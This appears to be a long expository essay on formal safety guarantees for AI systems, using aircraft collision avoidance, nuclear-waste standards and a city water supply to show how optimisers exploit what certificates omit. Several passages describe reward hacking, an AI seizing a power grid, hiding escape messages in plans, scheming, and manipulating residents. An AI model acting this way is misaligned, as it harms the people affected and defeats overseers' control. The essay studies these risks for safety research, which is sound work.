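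### Keeping a way out in aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have compared safety for a few seconds with safety for ever in a real aviation system, ACAS X. It advises pilots of large aircraft to change their rate of climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) examined a version of it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it.

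ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores so large that verifying the system directly was impractical. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe, proved them correct with a theorem prover, and compared them with the table. In their model, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the horizontal velocity between the two aircraft are constant. The pilot who receives the advice starts to follow it within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration, but can otherwise respond in many ways.

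Researchers verifying ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, first required each piece of advice to prevent a near collision for all future time, if the pilot kept following it. The system's designers found this too strict. To disturb pilots as little as possible, ACAS X often gives mild advice early in an encounter, such as "do not climb", and strengthens it later if necessary. Many of the apparent violations were false alarms because the system could still strengthen its advice.

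An obvious way to relax the rule is to require safety only for the next few seconds. Jeannin and colleagues proved a theorem for this case too, but they call flying on such a guarantee "inherently unsafe", because the aircraft may have no way to avoid each other when the time runs out. They used it only as a component of a better condition, which they call *safeable*:

**Advice is safeable if it is safe for ε seconds and some follow-up advice at that point would be safe for ever.**

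The test takes the lowest and highest position and speed that the aircraft could have after ε seconds, and checks whether the strongest advice in the same or the opposite direction would still prevent a near collision. This is a terminal condition, so the system can give advice that would be dangerous to follow forever, as long as some later advice would always be able to prevent a near collision.

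A related set of slides, *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, divides the states of an encounter into four groups. In a safeable state, the aircraft can still avoid a collision at the next step whatever the system does now. In a critical state, it can do so only if the system acts correctly now. In an unsafe state, no action guarantees avoiding a collision, and in a failed state, a collision has happened or is unavoidable. A certificate that covers only the time up to a deadline is valid even if the aircraft is in an unsafe state at that deadline.

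Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advice at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. A counterexample was a state where the advice failed the test although other available advice would have passed. They repeated the tests with 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration:

| Condition on the advice | Counterexamples, depending on the assumptions |
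|---|---|
| Safe for ever if the pilot keeps following it | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Safeable | 32 to 899 million |

The stricter test covered only the roughly 196 billion states where the system had not yet given advice. In another 10 to 14 billion states, no available advice passed the test.

In one safeable counterexample, two descending aircraft were 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. ACAS X advised one pilot, who was already descending at 2,000 feet a minute, to maintain the descent. Later, neither the strongest advice available, to descend at 2,500 feet a minute, nor a reversal would have separated the aircraft in time. Telling the pilot at the start not to descend would have avoided the near collision. Jeannin and colleagues gave a set of such encounters to ACAS X's designers for testing.

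The counts don't measure how dangerous ACAS X was, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so some counterexamples are harmless. The comparison also covered only the points stored in the table and assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were.

The unending guarantee is also narrower than it sounds, because it holds for ever only if the other aircraft never turns or changes its vertical speed. Once that aircraft does either, the proof no longer applies. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticised earlier analyses for severe restrictions of this sort, which limit the guarantees in real encounters.

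### What an unending guarantee assumes

An invariant requires disturbances of limited size, because its third condition has to hold for every disturbance in the model. A bell curve has no largest value, so if daily water use follows one, no range of reservoir levels can meet that condition, and a wider range only delays the failure.

Some kinds of randomness do allow an unending guarantee. Ammann's list of possible certificates includes supermartingales, which are functions whose average next value is never higher than the present one. Suppose that B is such a function, that it is never negative, and that it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Then:

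**Pr(the system is ever unsafe) ≤ B(starting state)**

The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with one penny, never borrows and never gets favourable odds. The chance of reaching 100 pence is at most 1%, however long the gambler plays. Such a function can exist when the noise fades as the system settles, for example when the dosing error shrinks as the chlorine approaches its target. It can't give a useful bound if the noise persists and has no maximum size.

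Engineers can instead assume a limit, such as a maximum of 12 million litres a day, and prove an invariant from that assumption. The guarantee still has an end date in practice, because the chance that the assumption will fail on at least one day grows with the number of days.

An invariant also needs a closed list of variables, meaning that the next state may depend only on the present state, the action and a disturbance within the allowed range. The reservoir level alone is not enough, because tomorrow's level also depends on how much water the wells can supply. The engineers could add the aquifer to the state, but they would then also have to model rainfall, farming and whatever else affects it. Alternatively, they could treat a fall in supply as a disturbance of limited size. That is reasonable for 30 days, but a slow decline will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

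### Checking that the model still fits

If a proof with no end date depends on assumptions that may fail, one precaution is to keep checking them. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) makes such checks part of the proof. Its system starts with a set of possible models and takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. After each step, it discards any model that the observed result contradicts. One version chooses safe actions that will expose wrong models, because each model it discards leaves it with more actions to choose from.

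Fulton and Platzer prove by induction that the system stays safe. The accurate model is in the set of models at the start and is never discarded, because no observation contradicts it. Every action is therefore safe according to the accurate model. In a simulated test, a car had to keep its distance from the car in front while an unknown factor distorted its acceleration. The system had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, while an earlier method had 204. Fulton and Platzer also extended the approach to a car that has to cross a junction and then avoid a pedestrian. This again requires a terminal condition, namely that every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second.

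The proof depends on having an accurate model in the original set. If observations contradicted every model, the rule "act safely according to all remaining models" would permit any action, because no model would be left to rule anything out. A real system would then need a backup. A run-time check also detects only errors that affect what the sensors measure. Readings of pressure, reservoir level and chlorine could agree for years with a model that ignored the aquifer, until the wells began to fail. Ammann presents run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence, which seems right when nobody can be sure that the original set contains an accurate model.

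### Building large guarantees from small ones

A closed list of variables for a whole city would be enormous. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, provide a mathematical framework for proving things about parts of a system and combining the results. Each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. In their notation, φ(s) means that state s is safe, α(i) that input i meets the assumption, and γ(o) that output o meets the guarantee. The function u gives the next state, and v gives the output. A part is certified if:

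**φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).**

The first half is an invariant that holds as long as the inputs stay within assumed limits. Suppose a treatment plant stays safe if the flow into it never exceeds a certain rate, and the pumping station is guaranteed to stay below that rate. Engineers can verify the two separately and then check that the guarantees imply the assumptions. This works even if the parts affect each other in a loop, because each part's output depends only on the present state and affects the other parts at the next step.

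Capucci and Myers also give a rule for coarse models. If a coarse model is certified and the detailed system matches it, the certificate carries over to the detailed system. In the simplest case, with σ as the function that reads the coarse state off the detailed one, the two match if:

**σ(u(s, i)) = u′(σ(s), i′)**

Here u′ and i′ are the coarse versions of the update and the input. Taking a detailed step and then discarding the detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and then taking a coarse step. Two cities with the same reservoir level but different aquifers could have different reservoir levels the next day, so a model of the reservoir level alone would fail this test unless it allowed for a range of outcomes.

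ARIA supported the work, which is purely theoretical so far. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future research. The framework could make it manageable to prove long-lasting guarantees about large systems, but somebody still has to justify the assumptions at the system's outer boundary, such as those about rainfall and people.

### A regulator's answer for a million years

American regulators faced the same choice over the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year, but only for the first 10,000 years. The Department of Energy had to estimate the highest dose after that, but did not have to keep the dose below any limit. The EPA argued that the uncertainties over longer periods were too great for a licensing decision.

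In 1995, the National Academy of Sciences had advised against limiting the safety standard for buried nuclear waste to 10,000 years. It found that the risk might peak tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, as the containers failed and radioactive material moved through the rock. A repository could therefore meet a 10,000-year standard partly by delaying the release until the 10,000 years had passed. The academy also judged the geology stable enough to assess for about a million years.

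In July 2004, in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off. Congress had required the EPA to follow the Academy's findings, and the court ruled that the agency had not done so. The court did not decide how long the standard should last.

The EPA proposed a second limit of 350 millirem a year in 2005 and reduced it to 100 millirem in the final rule of 2008. The standard now has two tiers:

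| Period after closure | Maximum dose per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirem (0.15 millisieverts) |
| From 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirem (1 millisievert) |

For comparison, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The standard still has an end date, but the EPA now ties it to how long the geology can be modelled and when the harm is likely to peak. The looser second limit allows for weaker knowledge of the distant future without dropping the limit altogether. An AI certificate could similarly set tight limits for 30 days and looser ones on the reservoir and the aquifer for ten years.

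The EPA could set a million-year limit only by requiring analysts to assume that society, human biology and technology will stay as they are today, even as the geology and climate change. This assumption is reasonable for a repository, because buried waste has little influence on how people live. It would be much harder to defend for an AI that deals with a city's residents every day, since changes in how they live may be among its most important long-term effects.

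## The case that an optimiser will exploit what the certificate omits

A certificate separates plans that pass from plans that fail, but a city can run its waterworks on only one plan. The choice among passing plans is usually made by a search for the lowest cost or the highest score. Even if very few passing plans do serious harm that the certificate doesn't cover, the search may select one of them.

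### How a search finds the gap

The argument has four steps, and each depends on a premise that could be false:

1. The certificate lets through every plan that keeps the macro variables safe up to the horizon. Some of these plans must do serious harm to other things, or later.
2. An optimiser, meaning any process that compares many plans and keeps the best-scoring one, chooses from the plans that pass. Its search must be wide enough to reach the harmful ones.
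3. Harmful plans tend to score better, because the harm saves money or helps with the task. The score must leave the harm out.
4. The optimiser therefore tends to choose a harmful plan. For this to matter, nobody must catch the problem before the damage is done.

Suppose that one passing plan in a thousand is harmful. An operator who picks a passing plan at random runs a risk of 0.1%. If the harmful plans are also the cheapest, an optimiser that keeps the cheapest of n randomly drawn plans ends up with a harmful one with this probability:

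**1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ**

Suppose each plan independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and harmful plans score better than the rest. The chance that the optimiser picks a harmful plan is then about 10% if it compares a hundred plans and more than 99.99% if it compares ten thousand. But if harmful plans score no better than the rest, the risk stays at 0.1% however many plans it compares. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether harmful plans score better. It doesn't require the AI to be hostile, or even to know about the harm.

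A good record under human operators is weak evidence that a gap in the certificate is safe. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this problem in its definition of reward hacking, in which a stand-in measure tracks the real aim under some ordinary policy, but a policy optimised for the stand-in does worse at the real aim than the ordinary one. If cautious engineers never ran the aquifer low, decades of their records would suggest that good pressure and chlorine readings are enough.

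Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a convenient proxy for harm can match people's judgements in normal conditions but stop matching them once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A specification may therefore need to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe. One of the paper's examples is an AI that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted, let alone do serious damage.

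The result applies to an AI that knows its environment and finds the best policy, in a world where pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill would end far worse than acting at random. These conditions fit an AI with wide powers better than one that can only set pumps and valves. But a certificate doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because a rule that ranks every unsafe outcome last and the others by cost is still a fixed, imperfect objective.

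### A cheap plan that empties the aquifer

Consider a larger city, which needs 100 megalitres of water a day (a megalitre is a million litres). It has two sources:

| Source | Cost per megalitre | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| River | £300 | 90 megalitres a day |
| Aquifer | £100 | 3,600 megalitres in store, refilling by 20 a day |

If the aquifer runs empty, seawater flows in and ruins it permanently. The reservoir evens out demand over the day but holds no real reserve. The AI must find the cheapest plan that qualifies for a 30-day certificate for pressure, reservoir level and chlorine.

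The cheapest plan takes all 100 megalitres from the aquifer each day, at £10,000 a day. The aquifer falls by 80 megalitres a day and still holds 1,200 on day 30, so the taps run normally and the certificate is valid. The aquifer is empty on day 45. The river can supply only 90 megalitres a day, so the city is 10 megalitres short every day from then on.

A sustainable plan takes 80 from the river and 20 from the aquifer, which is as much as flows back in. It would earn the same certificate, but the optimiser rejects it because it costs £26,000 a day, which is £16,000 more, and neither the score nor the certificate counts the water left underground.

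A random choice could also drain the aquifer, but probably more slowly. The aquifer has to supply at least 10 megalitres a day, so the possible draws run from 10 to 100. A draw of 55, the midpoint, would empty it in about 103 days. The engineers would then have ten weeks after the first certificate expired to notice the falling water table, compared with 15 days under the cheapest plan.

### Different gaps need different repairs

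Whether a longer horizon would help depends on why the aquifer went unprotected. If the world model includes the aquifer, a verifier with a 60-day horizon would reject the plan above, because the shortage would begin before day 60. The cheapest plan that passed would draw 80 megalitres a day and empty the aquifer on day 60. With a one-year horizon, the cheapest plan would draw about 30 megalitres a day and empty it on day 365. Each extension slows the damage, but the aquifer still runs out as the certificate expires, because the score gives no value to water left at that point.

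A terminal condition, which requires a safe continuation to exist at the horizon, prevents this. As long as the aquifer still holds some water, the city can continue safely by switching to the sustainable plan. Under monthly certificates, the AI could still draw 100 a day in the first month, since 1,200 would remain at the end of it. It could draw just under 60 a day in the second month, and only about 20 from the third month on. The aquifer would then stay barely above empty, so a sensible city would set a higher minimum.

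Suppose the engineers left the aquifer out and modelled the wells as a source that can always supply 100 megalitres a day. This is true for the first 30 days, so the first certificate is sound. Extending it to 60 days, ten years or all time using the same model would make it false. The model would still satisfy the terminal condition, because its wells never fail.

Even a complete world model would not protect something the specification leaves out. Suppose the aquifer feeds a marsh, which dries up when the store falls below 1,500 megalitres. The cheapest plan reaches that level on day 27, while the first certificate is still in force. The certificate remains valid because the marsh isn't one of the macro variables.

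With monthly renewal, the cases compare as follows:

| What is missing | What the cheapest certified plans do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any requirement about the time after the horizon | Empty the aquifer on day 60 | Add a terminal condition |
| The aquifer, from the world model | Empty the aquifer on day 45, during a second certificate that is false | Model the aquifer |
| The marsh, from the specification | Dry out the marsh on day 27 | Add the marsh to the specification |

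Omitted variables are harder to address than the fixed time horizon, because engineers can write a terminal condition for any variable they already model, but they can't model a variable that nobody has thought of.

### When leaving something out is costly

The cheap plan takes from something that nobody counted in order to improve something that somebody did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a full optimiser always does this under certain assumptions. They describe the world by L attributes that people value, such as clean water or free time. More of each is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. The AI has a proxy objective that rises with only some of the attributes, and it pushes that objective as high as possible. Then:

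**If the world settles in a state s\*, then s\*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits.**

The proof takes one step. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The minimum might be tolerable, so a second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If and only if this condition holds, every incomplete proxy can drive value below any chosen level when optimised, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

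Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the system optimises only two of the four. Total value rises at first, but the losses eventually outweigh the gains whichever two it optimises.

The theorems don't apply directly to a pass-or-fail specification, because their proxy always rewards a further increase, while any water pressure within the permitted range passes. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which is meant to reduce the incentive to keep optimising. An AI that only had to find a plan that passes would gain nothing by emptying the aquifer.

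The incentive to exploit omissions returns once the AI also has to minimise cost, and the one-step proof works almost unchanged. The AI can save money by reducing any attribute that is in neither the score nor the certificate, and still pass. It can also reduce an attribute that is only in the certificate to the edge of its permitted range. The certificate therefore protects the water pressure in the mains, perhaps with no margin, but not the aquifer. The water supply after day 30 is also in neither the score nor the certificate, so the same reasoning applies to the time horizon.

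This still assumes that the AI optimises fully and that the omitted attribute competes with low pumping costs. The aquifer does compete, but many things in a city have little to do with the cost of pumping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the AI holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. They acknowledge that this is hard to enforce when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown.

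Listing every attribute would not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently from the way people do. A restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

Another of their results offers some support for pass-or-fail specifications. Suppose the world has 1,000 possible states and people rate each from 0 to 1. If no state is rated 1, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic, because it may give the worst state the top rating. If 400 states are rated 1 and people use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy must misjudge at least 401 states.

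"Catastrophic" here, however, means that every optimiser ends up with the worst possible value, no matter how it breaks ties. Suppose that a proxy rates all 400 good states correctly but also gives a perfect rating to one terrible state. An AI that chose at random among the 401 would almost certainly land on a good one. If it broke the tie by cost and the terrible state were the cheapest, it would choose that state every time. A pass-or-fail specification creates this kind of tie, and in the water example cost breaks it.

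### When nobody can game a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy can never make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total score of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected total under the true objective. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with:

**J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)**

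In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can't increase it by cleaning fewer rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such safe simplifications don't exist when policies can choose actions with any probabilities. Unless the proxy or the true objective rates all policies equally, an unhackable proxy must rank policies in the same order as the true objective. This is because the total reward under each objective is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the two rankings differ at all, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. The theorem covers finite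 environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The result also holds for any smaller set of policies in which one can adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving the set. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy that is simpler or coarser than the true ranking can exist.

A certificate restricts the set of policies by comparing a probability with a limit. It isn't a reward function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But if some policy passes by some margin, policies with slightly different action probabilities pass too, so the certified set has volume. Within that set, a cost score is still hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does.

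The theorem would not apply if a city approved only a short, fixed list of pumping schedules, but the city would still need a score that ranks them safely. Ranking by cost would put even the two plans above in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely a search is to find it. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation itself; a certificate limits only the policies.

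### Dickson's criticism and Ammann's reply

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees against the most serious threats will fail because of what they omit. For example, engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance rover's Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

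Biology would be much harder to model. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus affects people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson therefore expects guarantees about rough approximations at best, and only "over short periods of time".

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a model has to be sound but need not be complete. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. That test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. A sceptical commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound approximation of this kind for human psychology.

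Soundness prevents false certificates. If the engineers don't know how much water the aquifer holds, a sound model has to allow for the wells failing, and the verifier would refuse every plan because the river alone can't meet demand. But once they know that the wells will last 30 days, the certificate for the cheap plan is sound but does nothing to protect the aquifer. Ammann's reply answers Dickson's objection about imperfect models better than it answers the argument about selection.

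Ammann says that even guarantees over short time horizons could help a lot. One suggested design checks only whether a simple backup controller could still recover the system if it took over within the next couple of steps. This check works like a terminal condition applied at every step, so it would protect the aquifer if the engineers' definition of "recoverable" included the aquifer's level.

Ammann also considers an AI that hides dangerous effects in a plan that passes verification. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the plan is the only solution to the problem. The AI can then only give that plan or decline, so it can't choose among plans for hidden reasons. This is a strong defence against a scheming AI, but it doesn't correct a bad criterion. If the problem is to find the cheapest plan with a 30-day certificate, the only solution is to take everything from the aquifer.

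A specification that lists what is allowed would leave an optimiser less room than one that lists what is forbidden. In the discussion under Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another of the researchers behind guaranteed-safe AI, describes a DNA synthesiser that can make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. If the machine instead blocked a list of known pathogens, an optimiser could look for a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. With an approved list, anything people failed to consider is forbidden by default. Such a list is practical for a machine with one kind of output, but nobody could list every acceptable effect of running a city's water supply.

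## The case for limiting the optimiser as well as its effects

If nobody can list every acceptable effect, another option is to leave the certificate incomplete and change how the optimiser searches for plans. A restricted guarantee may be acceptable if the optimiser has little reason or little ability to exploit what the certificate omits. Dalrymple's design combines the proof with several such measures. The city whose cheapest certified plan empties its aquifer in 45 days is a good test of them, because a measure helps there only if it leads the optimiser to a different plan.

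### Scores that stop rising

A score without a maximum always rewards further effort. Dalrymple would give the score a maximum and a minimum, or make it a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a catastrophe happened. The task should be limited enough that a search can find a plan with the top score. The score should also depend on the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions, because otherwise a plan could score well no matter how it reached a good final state.

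A yes-or-no score still leaves a reason to seek power. The AI can't be certain of success, and more control over its surroundings almost always raises the probability a little. Dalrymple would therefore stop counting at some reasonable probability, such as 98%:

**score = min(probability of success, 0.98)**

If ordinary pumping keeps the water safe with probability 98.4%, and controlling the regional electricity grid would raise that to 99.9%, both plans score 0.98, so the AI gains nothing by taking over the grid. It also gains nothing from schemes that act through an omitted variable or take months to work.

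This works only while an ordinary plan can reach the cap. If a drought brings ordinary pumping down to 97%, the optimiser can gain another point from the grid. The cap must also be at least as high as the certificate requires.

A cap also produces ties between plans, and if the AI breaks them by choosing the cheapest plan, the aquifer empties as before. The AI could instead examine plans in random order and stop at the first one that reaches the cap. In the earlier example, where one passing plan in a thousand is harmful, this would keep the risk at 0.1%, but the city would give up the savings from a longer search.

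That figure assumes that harmful plans are rare. Joe Collman questions this in a forum exchange with Dalrymple (known online as davidad), collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. A specification doesn't capture everything people care about, so most ways of avoiding catastrophe as the specification defines it might still be highly undesirable. Dalrymple thinks the most likely failure is an AI that does nothing. People could probably specify some valuable jobs well enough to avoid this, such as installing solar panels with robots that talk to people only from a tightly structured script.

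### Short plans and limited knowledge

Dalrymple would also limit and penalise the complexity of any plan that leaves the sealed environment, mainly so that the plan has no room for a long hidden message that could help the AI escape.

Limiting plans to k bits also restricts the optimiser's choice to at most 2ᵏ plans, but even ten bits allow 1,024. If one random plan in a thousand is harmful and scores well on the optimiser's objective, an optimiser that compares 1,024 plans picks a harmful one about 64% of the time. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also rule out nearly every useful plan.

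Complexity limits are better suited to stopping elaborate schemes. They would not protect the aquifer, because "take all the water from the wells" is a very short plan. A plan that follows rainfall and the water table is longer, so a complexity penalty would discourage it. In the davidad collection, Collman makes a similar objection about manipulation, since an AI can mislead people by leaving information out. Collman doubts that reducing any simple quantity reliably makes a system safer, unless the reduction is so extreme that the system becomes useless.

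Restricting what the optimiser knows is more promising. Dalrymple would build the final policy from scratch inside a world model that people understand, with no direct access to real data. If that model contains nothing about how residents respond to persuasive wording, no plan can score better by persuading them. Somebody could still misuse the design by adding a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. A clever system might also infer what the real world is like from oddities in the model, although Dalrymple expects few flaws that would allow this.

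Omitting a variable from the AI's model prevents the AI from aiming at it, but the AI can still damage it by accident. For example, an optimiser whose model omits an aquifer can empty it because the model lists well water at £100 a megalitre.

### A penalty for changing the world

Dalrymple would also discourage accidental damage by subtracting points for divergence from the status quo, meaning what would happen if no powerful AI acted. If the city had been drawing 20 megalitres a day from the aquifer, a plan that draws 100 would lose points even though the specification doesn't mention the aquifer, but only if the world model includes it.

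Dalrymple recognises that, by default, the penalty gives the AI an incentive to take control of irrelevant variables so that they follow the forecast. Suppose the forecast without the AI is that residents will use 100 megalitres a day. The AI can then avoid a penalty by making sure that they use exactly 100, perhaps by cutting the pressure whenever they start to use more.

The proposed remedy is to assume Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour and base the penalty on the worst case. For example, residents left to themselves might use anywhere from 80 to 120 megalitres. If the AI holds them to 100, the divergence could be up to 20. If it leaves them alone, they use whatever they would have used anyway and the divergence is zero in every case, so not interfering is the best way to keep the penalty low.

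The commenter Wei Dai, whose question also appears in the davidad collection, was worried about AI systems that use propaganda to drive people effectively insane. Dalrymple answered that the penalty and the uncertainty would steer the search away from such plans. Dai doubted that this would work, and asked how anyone would define divergence so that it permits the butterfly effects of useful actions but forbids propaganda.

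The objection is serious, and Knightian uncertainty makes it harder to answer. A wide enough set of models will include one in which starting a pump early leads to a very different city. If the penalty counts that possibility, the AI can do nothing. If the penalty counts only coarse effects within 30 days, the AI could start the pump, but it could also cause a slow change in public opinion that nobody could measure by day 30.

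Dalrymple suggests elsewhere that very capable systems should have no mental influence on people except by achieving their agreed goals. Collman replied that this still lets a malicious superintelligence manipulate people indirectly, which falls short of what "guaranteed safe" means.

### Removing the reason to influence people

Another commenter suggested to Dalrymple that the score could ignore the irrelevant variables instead of penalising changes to them. The AI would calculate each plan's score as if those variables had kept their status quo values, so it would have no reason to change them or to hold them still.

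Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this idea. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. Their analysis uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An AI can have an incentive to control a variable only if some path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward. For scoring purposes, they cut the arrows that lead from the action to the delicate variables, Z:

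**score of action a = expected reward if the AI does a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action**

In the first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific score takes the long way, because it calculates its score as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to changes in the delicate variable but has no reason to cause them.

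The second test simulated an article recommendation service whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Ordinary training encouraged users to develop more predictable tastes. Path-specific scoring slowed this drift but didn't stop it, and did so without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to be bad when nobody is trying to cause any. Residents' opinions of their water company may be fairly stable, but the aquifer is not. If the score assumed that the aquifer stayed at its normal level, the draining plan would look fine even after day 45, because the calculation would treat the wells as full. The city should therefore use path-specific scoring for its residents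 and a firm limit for its groundwater.

Someone also has to draw the diagram and decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish the effects needed to calculate the score, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### Measuring impact on a coarse scale

Impact measures try to avoid listing what matters. The formula in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* subtracts a penalty R from the AI's score for its task, u:

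**U = u − μR, where R = max over v of | P(v | AI switched on) − P(v | AI never switched on) |**

Here v is one combination of values for the coarse variables described earlier, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The probabilities are the AI's own estimates. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast, and the apricots sway the vote that decides a very close election. The effect is enormous, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so the penalty is small.

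Armstrong had explored the idea in earlier online posts, where readers argued over whether chaos cancels out. One commenter offered a simplified model in which a hurricane forms if an odd number of small random events occur. Changing one event always changes the outcome but barely changes the probability. If there are a hundred other events, each with a 10% chance, the probability of a hurricane stays within about one ten-billionth of 50% whatever the AI does.

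Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thought a single predictable side effect would be enough to cause trouble. If the AI predicted that its answer would lead a researcher to end a relationship, it might go to extreme lengths to reunite the couple.

The commenter's remedy was to count only changes outside the AI's sealed box during the next hour. People would destroy everything in the box except the answer, and read it after the hour. A critic asked whether this was just a one-hour time limit, a short output and a destroyed computer. The commenter agreed that it was only a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box. This version of the impact measure has the same weakness as a 30-day certificate, since the answer can have any effect after the hour.

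Armstrong and Levinstein concede several problems with their approach. A very powerful AI could take control of the world and set their variables to whatever values it liked, so the measure has to stop it before it gets that far. Setting the penalty weight, μ, is also risky. People could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually, but the next step might be dangerous even after a million harmless ones. There may be no safe setting at all, because news that an AI had done anything useful could itself change the world. They suggest exempting the AI's output from the penalty, which confines the danger to the output but doesn't make the output safe. Several low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together.

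Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, describes how an AI might satisfy a simple impact measure in disastrous ways. An AI that cures cancer might kill people to keep the death rate from falling. If every action already disturbs the weather as much as possible, a penalty on impact won't discourage the AI from causing a hurricane on purpose. Counting only foreseeable effects would help, but Yudkowsky asks whether releasing poison would then be acceptable as long as nobody knew who would be hurt.

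Yudkowsky also concedes that "low impact" may still be much simpler to define than "no bad impact". Even an imperfect measure could help sort a plan's effects by size so that operators can review the large ones, which is probably its best use at the waterworks. An operator who saw "aquifer: down 67% by day 30" at the top of the list could reject the plan without a theory of impact.

Every impact measure needs something to compare the world with. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three choices, each with its own problem:

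| Comparison | Problem | What might happen at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the AI started | The AI resists changes that other people make | It holds demand down when new houses go up |
| The world if the AI had never acted | The AI reverses its own past effects, even if that does harm | It brings back the shortages it ended years ago |
| The world if the AI stops acting now | Stopping may itself be harmful | Idle pumps leave the taps dry, so normal service counts as a large impact |

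The last comparison also has to cover a long enough period to include delayed effects. A 30-day comparison would miss the water shortage that begins after day 45.

Some measures count lost options instead of changed quantities. One that Naiff and Goel describe, called relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state s:

**impact = average over s of max( reach(baseline, s) − reach(actual, s), 0 )**

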